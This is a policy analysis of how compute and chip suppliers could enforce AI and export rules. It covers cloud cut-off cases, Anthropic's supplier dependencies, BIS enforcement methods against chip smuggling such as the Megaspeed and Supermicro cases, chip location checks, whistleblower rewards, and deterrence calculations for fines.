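The table applies the comparison to two imaginary developers. The small one rents all its computing power from one provider. The large one uses three providers, and the one making the threat supplies 40% of its computing power. The other two can replace half of that, so the developer loses a fifth of its sales until it finds more capacity. The large developer's revenue is close to that of Anthropic, which had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. All the other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

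| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $2 million | $4 billion |
| Revenue lost after a cut-off | $4 million (all sales for two months) | $4.8 billion (a fifth of sales for six months) |
| Cost of migrating | $2 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of releasing the next model six months late | $4 million | $4 billion |
| Total loss, L | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Chance that the provider acts, p | 30% | 2% |
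| p × L | $3 million | $200 million |
| Duty to file reports and admit an auditor | Costs $0.3 million: complies | Costs $50 million: complies |
| Duty to postpone a release by three months | Costs $2 million: complies | Costs $2 billion: refuses |

Both developers would postpone the release if they put the chance of a cut-off above 20%. They decide differently only because the large one does not believe the threat. A provider loses little by dropping a small customer, so a 30% chance seems plausible if a regulator is watching. It would lose much more by dropping a customer that pays billions of dollars a year, so even an estimate of 2% could be too high.

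If these assumptions are roughly right, suppliers can get even the largest developers to take inexpensive steps, such as filing reports, but will struggle to make them hold back a product. A regulator can raise p by penalizing suppliers that fail to act, but only if the penalty exceeds what the supplier would lose by acting.

### Three customers that lost their cloud services

The best-documented cases of a provider cutting off a customer involve a social network, a military intelligence unit and an oil refiner. None was an AI developer, but these cases give some idea of how quickly a provider can act and how well customers cope.

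Amazon acted fastest. Parler was popular with US conservatives and reported having 15 million accounts. On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud division emailed Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. Amazon said Parler had no effective process for dealing with posts that incited violence. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The site went offline on the night of January 10, and Parler told a court that it faced "extinction".

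Parler came back online on February 15, five weeks after Amazon cut it off, using a Los Angeles host called SkySilk (Turton, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*, 2021). Its older posts were no longer available (SiliconANGLE, *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host*, 2021). Other big technology companies had also cut Parler off (The New York Times, 2021), so Amazon's decision may not account for the whole delay. An AI developer would probably need longer to replace its supplier, because far more companies can host a website than can supply thousands of advanced chips at short notice.

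Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military went differently. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed the military's use of its technology that spring and found no breach of its terms, but after the report it hired a law firm to investigate again. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because it does not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

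Microsoft's decision took seven weeks, but the unit apparently moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the company's Dutch data center within days of the article, according to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. By May 2026 Israeli defense units had moved much of their other cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft enforced its own terms, but this probably did little to stop the surveillance. A fair process also somewhat reduces a supplier's leverage, because the customer can use the time it takes to leave. Microsoft took time to investigate and let the ministry present evidence that its use was legitimate, according to Microsoft's *Summary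 of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

The case also shows some of what a provider can find out without reading a customer's data. Microsoft read none of the ministry's data, but learned from its own financial records, internal documents and messages how much Dutch storage the ministry was using and that it was using AI services. Smith credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not get itself because of its privacy commitments.

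Nayara Energy, an Indian company with about 8% of the country's refining capacity, lost its Microsoft services because of who owned it. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara, and the EU sanctioned the refiner on July 18, 2025. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's Outlook email and Teams messaging, apparently on July 22, according to Reuters sources quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider, Rediff, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft.

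Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft had restored service by July 30, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Rediff had quickly replaced the email accounts, so most of Microsoft's power seems to have come from holding the old data. The cut-off penalized Nayara but could not induce it to comply, because Nayara had no quick way to change its owners.

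### Nvidia's instruction to data center operators

Nvidia has used its position to influence whom its customers sell to. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The fullest account is World Journal's *Nvidia突祭限制令 要求資料中心客戶的中國業務「不得過半」*, which cites the newspaper's five sources. Sales staff and regional teams passed on the instruction by word of mouth, not in writing. Two of the sources said it applies worldwide. It covers only future contracts, so operators can keep their existing rentals. TechRadar dates the instruction to that summer, before BIS's remote access rule.

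Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Its public statement was at odds with the instruction, saying that US policy encourages every cloud provider "to win business everywhere they can."

Nvidia cannot switch off chips that an operator already has, but the operator will want the next generation. Earlier in 2026 Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers that reduced the number of Asian companies able to buy its AI chips by more than half, so the threat of refusal is credible. In the inequality, p is high and L is the operator's future supply. C is also high, because Chinese companies are the largest group of data center customers in Southeast Asia, and one Singapore-based provider said it was hard to find enough other customers outside the United States. Operators that can't find enough may have to shrink.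 The same provider said the policy would hurt business "if strictly implemented", which suggests that operators did not yet know how strict Nvidia would be.

The instruction is also much looser than the law. An operator outside the United States with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to one Chinese company and still meet Nvidia's condition. That would be more than six times the computing power at which BIS now requires a license. The condition looks closer to BIS's older 50 percent test, although Nvidia counts all of an operator's Chinese customers together.

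An unwritten policy benefits Nvidia because the company can relax it for a favored customer or drop it without an announcement. That same flexibility gives regulators reason not to rely on it. Outsiders also can't easily check whom Nvidia has told, exactly what it said, or whether it has ever refused an order under the policy.

### Developers that supply themselves

The threat of a cut-off matters least to companies that own their data centers, such as Google. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was already taking place at the largest data center companies or in partnership with them. Ansari adds that providers' billing records, the easiest source of information on computing power, do not cover machines that developers run themselves.

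Such companies still depend on foundries and memory makers for new chips. But a foundry's refusal to supply them would take effect slowly, because the chips already installed would keep running. It would also be a poorly targeted way to enforce a safety rule, because it would affect Google's cloud customers, who use the same chips.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Anthropic rents its computing power, so in theory its providers have great leverage over it. Anthropic's filings for a stock market listing, made public in October 2026, show why the providers would hesitate to use that leverage.

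Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has committed up to $15 billion more under certain conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic, plus $6.2 billion of notes that it can convert into shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, and Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rental with $42 billion of notes.

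The rental contracts are larger still. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives these minimum commitments from the amended filing of November 2:

| Provider | Anthropic's minimum commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion |

The Google contract runs to 2033 and the Amazon contract to 2036. Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so leaving would be expensive. But it pays only as the providers deliver, so a provider that cut Anthropic off would presumably lose the remaining payments.

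Cutting Anthropic off would also lower the value of Amazon's shares in it. Press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion ahead of the listing, which would make a 9% stake worth $135 billion to $180 billion. If a cut-off reduced that value by a tenth, Amazon would lose at least $13.5 billion, plus any lost rent. Amazon seems very unlikely to accept that loss over a missed safety report unless the law required it.

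Yet the same providers have some reasons to be too harsh. In its filing, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It also warns that its reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The providers could restrict Anthropic's sales as well as its supply of chips, since 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who bought its models through the three clouds. A provider that wanted to weaken a rival might use a disputed breach of the rules as a pretext. So a regulator that leaves the decision to the provider risks no action when the provider's investment is at stake, and excessive action when the provider's own AI products would benefit.

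### Customers that split their work or move

If one provider refuses a customer, the customer can split its work among several others or across several countries. Ansari considers this the main difficulty with customer checks, which are simple for a single provider but need coordination between providers to be effective. Methods that identify AI training from usage data also become less accurate when the training is split across providers.

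The inequality changes greatly when other providers have spare capacity. Suppose the large developer in the earlier example could move all its work to its other two providers within a month without losing sales. It would still pay $1.2 billion to migrate, and a one-month delay to its next model would cost about $0.7 billion. L would fall from $10 billion to $1.9 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of postponing the release, so even a certain cut-off would not make the developer comply. Chip shortages make such a quick move unlikely at present, at least for the largest customers.

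Chinese companies have found a way around each new restriction, though at a higher cost. World Journal reports that more of them turned to renting chips abroad as Nvidia's stricter checks reduced smuggling. The instruction to data center operators and the remote access rule are now meant to limit these rentals. The companies could next move to a cloud provider that uses no American chips, but it would have to offer enough computing power to be worth the move.

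### Suppliers caught between two governments

A supplier that operates in many countries may face conflicting orders from different governments. In the Nayara case, Microsoft, a US company, suspended services to an Indian customer under European sanctions. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension and, in a statement quoted by S&P Global, blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. When Microsoft restored service, it said it was still in talks with the EU about continuing it. Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court did not have to decide whether an Indian company could demand a service that European law might forbid.

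Some governments prepare for such conflicts in their contracts. The Jerusalem Post describes a secret signaling arrangement in the Nimbus contract to alert Israel when Google or Amazon has handed over Israeli data under a foreign legal order. If the company cannot lawfully reveal which country is involved, it must pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. A legal opinion presented by The Guardian called this a way around US and European laws that forbid such disclosures. Israel also had the two companies set up data centers in Israel, which Globes says was meant to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulation.

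China has gone further and told its companies not to buy. In November 2025, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported new official guidance against using such chips in those centers. State-funded projects that were less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. The guidance covered even the H20, the most powerful AI chip that the United States then allowed Nvidia to sell in China. In January 2026, Chinese officials reportedly asked some technology companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chip (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Such requests weaken the conditions that BIS set for chip sales to China that same month, because a buyer has no reason to accept them if its own government won't let it order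 the chips.

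## How does a regulator find out that a supplier has broken its duties?

A regulator usually learns of a breach later than the companies involved, and often only because one of them or an employee reports it. BIS also looks for breaches itself by studying trade records, asking suppliers about their customers and sending officers to check that goods are where they should be. It may soon get location data from the chips too.

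BIS often has to prove both that an event happened, such as chips arriving in Shenzhen or a Chinese company renting too many of them in Kuala Lumpur, and that the supplier knew about it. Most of the evidence BIS can gather is much better for proving the event than the supplier's knowledge.

### Trade records

A smuggler can easily forge one document, but keeping every document consistent is harder. In one case, US prosecutors alleged that ALX Solutions, a small California exporter, sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The freight companies never paid for the goods, and the money came instead from Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million, according to Strohm and Shepard's *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*.

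Records are less useful when they are false from the start. *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* (Savov) describes an alleged network that relabeled Nvidia H100 and H200 chips as a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping them. An analyst searching export filings for Nvidia chips would probably have missed them. The monthly reports under the remote access rule are limited for a different reason, which is that they cover shipments to companies with US headquarters, and these are probably not the main smuggling risk.

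BIS has also struggled to use the records it has. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS looked for illegal shipments to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS specialists searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. One checked transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use BIS's guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments. The audit did not cover chips, and BIS may have improved since then, but the same enforcement staff are also responsible for chip exports.

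*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group outside government, used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The remote access rule requires a license for 758 H100s or more. A cluster of 758 would use less than 1 megawatt and could fit in an ordinary office building, so BIS can't expect to find most breaches of the rule by satellite.

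### Asking the supplier about its customer

A chip maker's sales records are a good place to start an inquiry, because the maker is at the top of the supply chain and the regulator can ask for them without alerting the buyer. BIS used this method in its best-known current case, which concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

The Commerce and Justice departments set out the timeline in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes:

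- In 2024 Commerce opened an inquiry, after its own monitoring turned up signs that someone was diverting chips.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In the same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

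The departments announced no charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

The departments did not explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped within weeks of the records request, which suggests that the request played some part. If so, a regulator can sometimes change a supplier's behavior just by asking questions. But the listing may not have stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments.

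Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thinks the Commerce Department acted much too late. Her letter, published in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), said the department had failed to restrict Megaspeed despite many months of warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. She also cited reports that Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it. Cantwell is a political opponent of the administration, but its own Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar complaint. He said several agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, according to International Business Times UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026).

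BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the list on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after its agents visited. Investigators can have good reasons to wait, such as to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew that BIS was interested in it. The department did not act on its suspicion for months, and if Cantwell and Bessent are right, the delay had little to do with finding evidence.

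### Sending an inspector

BIS calls its inspections "end-use checks". A specialist picks a shipment, the US side arranges the visit with the foreign government or company, and an officer goes to see whether the goods are there and who is using them. BIS then gives one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the goods as the license and the regulations allow. "Unfavorable" means that there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the business.

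BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, when BIS could still have stopped the export. Officers based at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in mid-2026. If it had about as many in fiscal year 2025, each did roughly 65 checks that year, covering everything BIS controls, not only chips.

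In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Its enforcement unit had 299 positions, and he asked for 669, with 65 officials abroad. Kessler had a reason to describe a shortage because he was asking for money, but the audit by GAO, Congress's audit office, also suggests one. Although BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, GAO found that it still needed long-term workforce planning.

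According to the audit, BIS rated 544 of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus favorable and 38 unfavorable. It rated the other 94, about one in seven, unverified, meaning that officers failed to get an answer. Specialists did not always follow up the bad results, and BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 cases it opened in those two years. An investigation generally takes four to five years, so the government might not penalize a breach committed today until 2030 or 2031, when the chips would be several generations old.

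### The dummy servers

A favorable rating is reliable only if the inspector saw the real goods. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with diverting AI servers to China, and the allegations illustrate how an inspection can fail. The servers came from Supermicro, a US manufacturer. One defendant is a co-founder of the company who was then a senior vice president and board member. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. The three are presumed innocent.

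The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. It had a shipping firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. (The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, and prosecutors have not said how much of it was diverted in total.)

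The manufacturer audited its customer in August 2025. To pass the audit, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. They later used some of these dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies.

An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can't detect this, but one who switches the machines on can. The inspector would not have to test many of them. If a fraction *d* of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is

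1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If one server in ten is a dummy, an inspector who tests 22 has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If they are all dummies, one test is enough. This works only if the inspector chooses which servers to test and arrives before the owner can borrow real ones.

Even a perfect inspection of this kind would miss a breach of the remote access rule, because the chips are real, switched on and in the right building, and the only problem is who is renting them. To find that out, an officer would have to examine the data center's contracts and usage records and ask who owns its customers.

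### Chips that report their location

Location checks would let a regulator test far more chips than its officers could visit. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and cannot be in mainland China.

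A smuggler can slow the reply down but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip that takes 60 milliseconds to answer could be anywhere within 9,000 kilometers, including next door on a congested network. A chip that never answers may be in China, in storage or broken, and someone has to go and look. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Like an inspection, a location check doesn't show who is using the chip.

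In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

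Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track where processors are for US government audits. This should help with honest operators that lose track of their chips. It will probably do less against smugglers, who have no reason to install the software on stolen or diverted chips.

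### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act is now likely to become law, though it had not as of early December.

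The Act may demand less than its name suggests. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be location signals or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating goods before the auditors arrive. This objection is serious because smugglers have allegedly already tried to cheat this type of check by staging the Supermicro dummies. If Commerce chose scheduled audits, the Act would mostly add more of the same checks.

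Chip makers would also have to give the government any credible information that someone might be diverting their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This duty may matter as much as the tracking. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce had to ask Nvidia for information.

### Proving what the supplier knew

If BIS finds a rack of banned chips in Shenzhen, it can use the serial numbers to trace the rack to its first buyer. But if the law punishes the seller only for a knowing breach, BIS must also prove what the seller's staff knew when they shipped it. The evidence is in emails, private messages and people's memories, mostly inside the company under investigation. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used encrypted messaging apps.

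People within a large company also don't all know the same things. Prosecutors say that one of Supermicro's most senior people ran the scheme and hid it from the compliance team, which was responsible for making sure the company obeyed export law.

The presumption of knowledge in the remote access rule makes it easier for the regulator to establish what a seller knew. BIS only has to prove that there was a warning sign, such as a data center's refusal to name its customers. The seller then has to show what it did to resolve the doubt. The dispute is therefore about records, which the seller holds, rather than what somebody was thinking.

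The presumption probably won't help much against a good forgery. A manufacturer that visited a warehouse, saw thousands of apparently genuine servers and wrote a report could argue that it had resolved its doubts.

Regulators can also enforce some duties without proving what the supplier knew. With record-keeping, for example, the missing record is itself the breach. BIS accused an affiliate of the camera maker Teledyne FLIR of failing to keep records of product demonstrations in China, which its license required, according to Mondaq (2026). This was one of several failings behind a $1 million settlement. Misunderstanding the law is no defense either. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, reportedly relied on a concept from customs law to conclude that it needed no license for certain shipments to China. BIS rejected the reasoning, and the company agreed to pay about $252 million.

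### Rewards for insiders

An employee may be able to prove both that the event happened and that the supplier knew about it, by handing over the shipping list and the emails about it. The employee also risks losing a career. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate passed in May 2026, would partly compensate for that risk. People whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At those rates, a case as large as the Applied Materials one would earn the person who reported it $25 million to $76 million.

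The bill would bar employers from dismissing or harassing an employee who makes a report, and BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a report it found credible. BIS could struggle to meet that deadline with its current staff, since large rewards will also attract weak tips. The bill went on to the House of Representatives.

These rewards should work best at big US suppliers, which have many employees and can pay large fines. They offer much less to a clerk at a shell company in Malaysia that will disappear before paying a fine. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

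### What a company gains by reporting itself

BIS learns of some breaches through voluntary self-disclosures. Exyte, a German engineering company, made one about its Shanghai subsidiary. BIS alleged that the subsidiary had caused the transfer of more than 800 items, worth about $2.85 million, to an Entity-Listed factory of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In January 2026 Exyte agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million. The maximum was more than $5 million, and according to Mondaq the reduction was at least partly due to the disclosure.

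The timing of a supplier's disclosure matters a great deal, as Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, learned in October 2026. Legal 500's *Too Late For A Declination* (2026) reports that the company received a whistleblower's complaint in April 2022 about sales to a Russian defense manufacturer and began an internal investigation. It told the Justice Department only in October 2022, after a journalist had asked it for comment and a few days before the journalist's article came out.

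The department decided that this was too late to count as voluntary. It might have dropped the case after a prompt disclosure. Instead, it signed a non-prosecution agreement, promising not to bring charges if the company met certain conditions for three years. Because the company had cooperated fully, the department halved its fine and did not appoint an outside monitor. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions, treated the same disclosure as voluntary. Extreme Networks paid about $2.02 million in total, on sales of less than $500,000.

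Six months is not long for an internal investigation across several countries, and a company could fairly complain that two departments gave it different answers. But the Justice Department's position makes sense if the aim is to learn about breaches it would otherwise miss, because it would have learned about this one from the press.

Whether a company discloses probably depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, which also affects how large a fine has to be. On Exyte's figures, a maximum fine of twice the value of the goods would be $5.7 million. A company that expected to pay $1.5 million if it confessed and the maximum if caught would save money by confessing only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 26%. Legal fees, reputation and the risk of prison for executives also matter, and should make companies more willing to come forward. Still, with 25 officials abroad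 and cases that take four or five years, some companies will guess that the chance is below 26% and say nothing.

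## How large must a fine be to change a supplier's conduct?

To deter a supplier, a fine has to make up for the breaches that the regulator never discovers. If BIS caught one illegal sale in ten and took back only the profit on that sale, the supplier would keep the profit from the other nine. The economist Gary Becker expressed this as a general condition in 1968. His condition suggests that the maximum US fine for export breaches is often too low to deter illegal AI chip sales by itself, because the chips are very profitable and BIS probably misses many well-hidden breaches.

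### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. For a company that cares only about its average result, and not about the risk around that average, a fine deters when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and penalizes the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains. A 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters a breach worth $900,000 but not one worth $1.1 million.

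Only the product of p and F matters here, so a government can get the same deterrence from frequent small fines or from rare large ones. Becker pointed out that rare large ones cost less, because investigators and courts are expensive, while a fine merely moves money from the offender to the public. In the extreme case, a government would catch almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on the few it caught.

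Becker noted, however, that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh. The crime statistics he cited also suggested that offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment. But those statistics covered crimes such as robbery and burglary, so they are a weak guide to how a chip company behaves.

### What a fine of twice the sale deters

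The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export control sets the maximum civil fine at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS adjusts the fixed sum for inflation, and its *Penalties* page lists it as $374,474. That figure dates from January 2025 but still applies because the government shutdown in late 2025 left officials without the price data they needed for a 2026 adjustment (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

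The fixed sum matters only for transactions worth less than about $187,000, and for breaches that involve no sale, such as a missing record. For a larger sale worth V, the maximum is 2V. If a share m of the sale is profit, the supplier gains m × V, and the fine deters when

p × 2V > m × V, or p > m / 2

At a profit margin of 50%, BIS would have to catch more than 25% of such sales. At 75%, close to Nvidia's gross margin in recent years, it would have to catch more than 37.5%. The table shows the fine needed at other detection rates, as a multiple of the sale's value.

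| Chance of detection | Break-even fine at a 50% margin | Break-even fine at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 times the sale | 15 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 7.5 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 3 times |
| 37.5% | 1.3 times | 2 times |

Nobody knows the real chance of detection, though it is probably higher for a big US manufacturer than for a shell company.

Delay makes the fine less effective. BIS investigations generally take four to five years, and a company that discounts future money by 10% a year treats a fine due in five years as worth 62% of its face value. The required detection rates then rise to about 40% and 60%.

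A chip shortage makes the fine more effective, because a manufacturer that can sell every chip lawfully gains only the premium an illegal buyer pays. If that premium is 10% of the price, a detection rate above 5% is enough to deter the sale. The same fine would deter much less if manufacturers had unsold chips.

The formula works worst against resellers. At the prices reported for October 2026, a smuggler who bought a rack of B300 chips for $600,000 and sold it in China for $2.8 million would make $2.2 million. If BIS takes the value from export papers that declare $600,000, the maximum fine is $1.2 million, which would not deter the smuggler even if detection were certain. If BIS uses the Chinese price, the maximum is $5.6 million, and the chance of detection would have to be 39% to deter the smuggler. Prosecutors can do more than BIS can with civil fines, because a court can imprison a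 convicted smuggler and confiscate the gross proceeds.

### The Applied Materials settlement

BIS's February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials is the clearest example of a maximum fine. The facts below come mainly from BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

Applied Materials had sold equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC since 2000, including 180 machines worth about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. In spring 2020 the company expected new US restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began planning to move part of its production to South Korea. On September 25, 2020, BIS told the company in an is-informed letter that certain items for SMIC now needed a license because of the risk of military use. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December, which extended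 the license requirement to everything under US export control.

The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials partly built each one in Massachusetts, then shipped it to its Korean subsidiary with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. Staff there completed and tested the main modules and sent them to SMIC. The company used this process for no other customer.

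Its trade staff believed that the work in Korea made the machines foreign products under "substantial transformation", a test from customs law. They wrote a checklist for the test, and when a machine passed, they manually overrode the company's automatic block on shipments to SMIC. BIS replied that the test appears nowhere in the export regulations.

BIS counted 56 violations. Fifty-four were shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth $118.45 million in total, and two were attempts, each involving equipment worth $3.9 million. BIS set the penalty at $252,500,300, exactly twice the combined value of $126,250,150. The two attempts therefore added $15.6 million to the penalty, as much as if the machines had reached SMIC. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the full penalty the second-highest it had ever imposed.

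Applied Materials must also audit its exports to China for 2026 and 2027 and send BIS the results. BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges, which would bar the company from trading in items under US export control. It suspended the denial as long as the company pays the fine and completes the audits.

According to Mondaq, BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum, often much less. BIS's penalty guidance, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, suggests why this case was different. It treats prior notice and senior managers' involvement as reasons for a harsher penalty. Applied Materials had received the is-informed letter, and its senior executives had committed to the Korean plan.

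If half of the $118.45 million from the 54 sales was profit, the company gained about $59 million, and a 24% chance of detection would have been enough for this fine to deter it. But the company also risked losing other sales to SMIC. BIS found that losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost it $112 million to $150 million in annual revenue, and that losing all of SMIC's business would have cost more than $1 billion a year. If the shipments kept that whole business, the fine was only about a quarter of one year's revenue from it. BIS's formula counts the value of each illegal sale but not the later sales that the illegal sale protects. A data center operator with one very large Chinese customer could have the same incentive to break the rules.

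The case is an imperfect test of deterrence, though. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the breach to its "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and BIS's order uses the same word. A company that thinks it is obeying the law has no reason to weigh the risk of a fine. Applied Materials was also waiting for BIS to decide on its license applications while competitors offered SMIC immediate delivery. Quick approval would have removed the motive for the Korean plan, although quick refusal might have strengthened it.

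### Costs other than the fine

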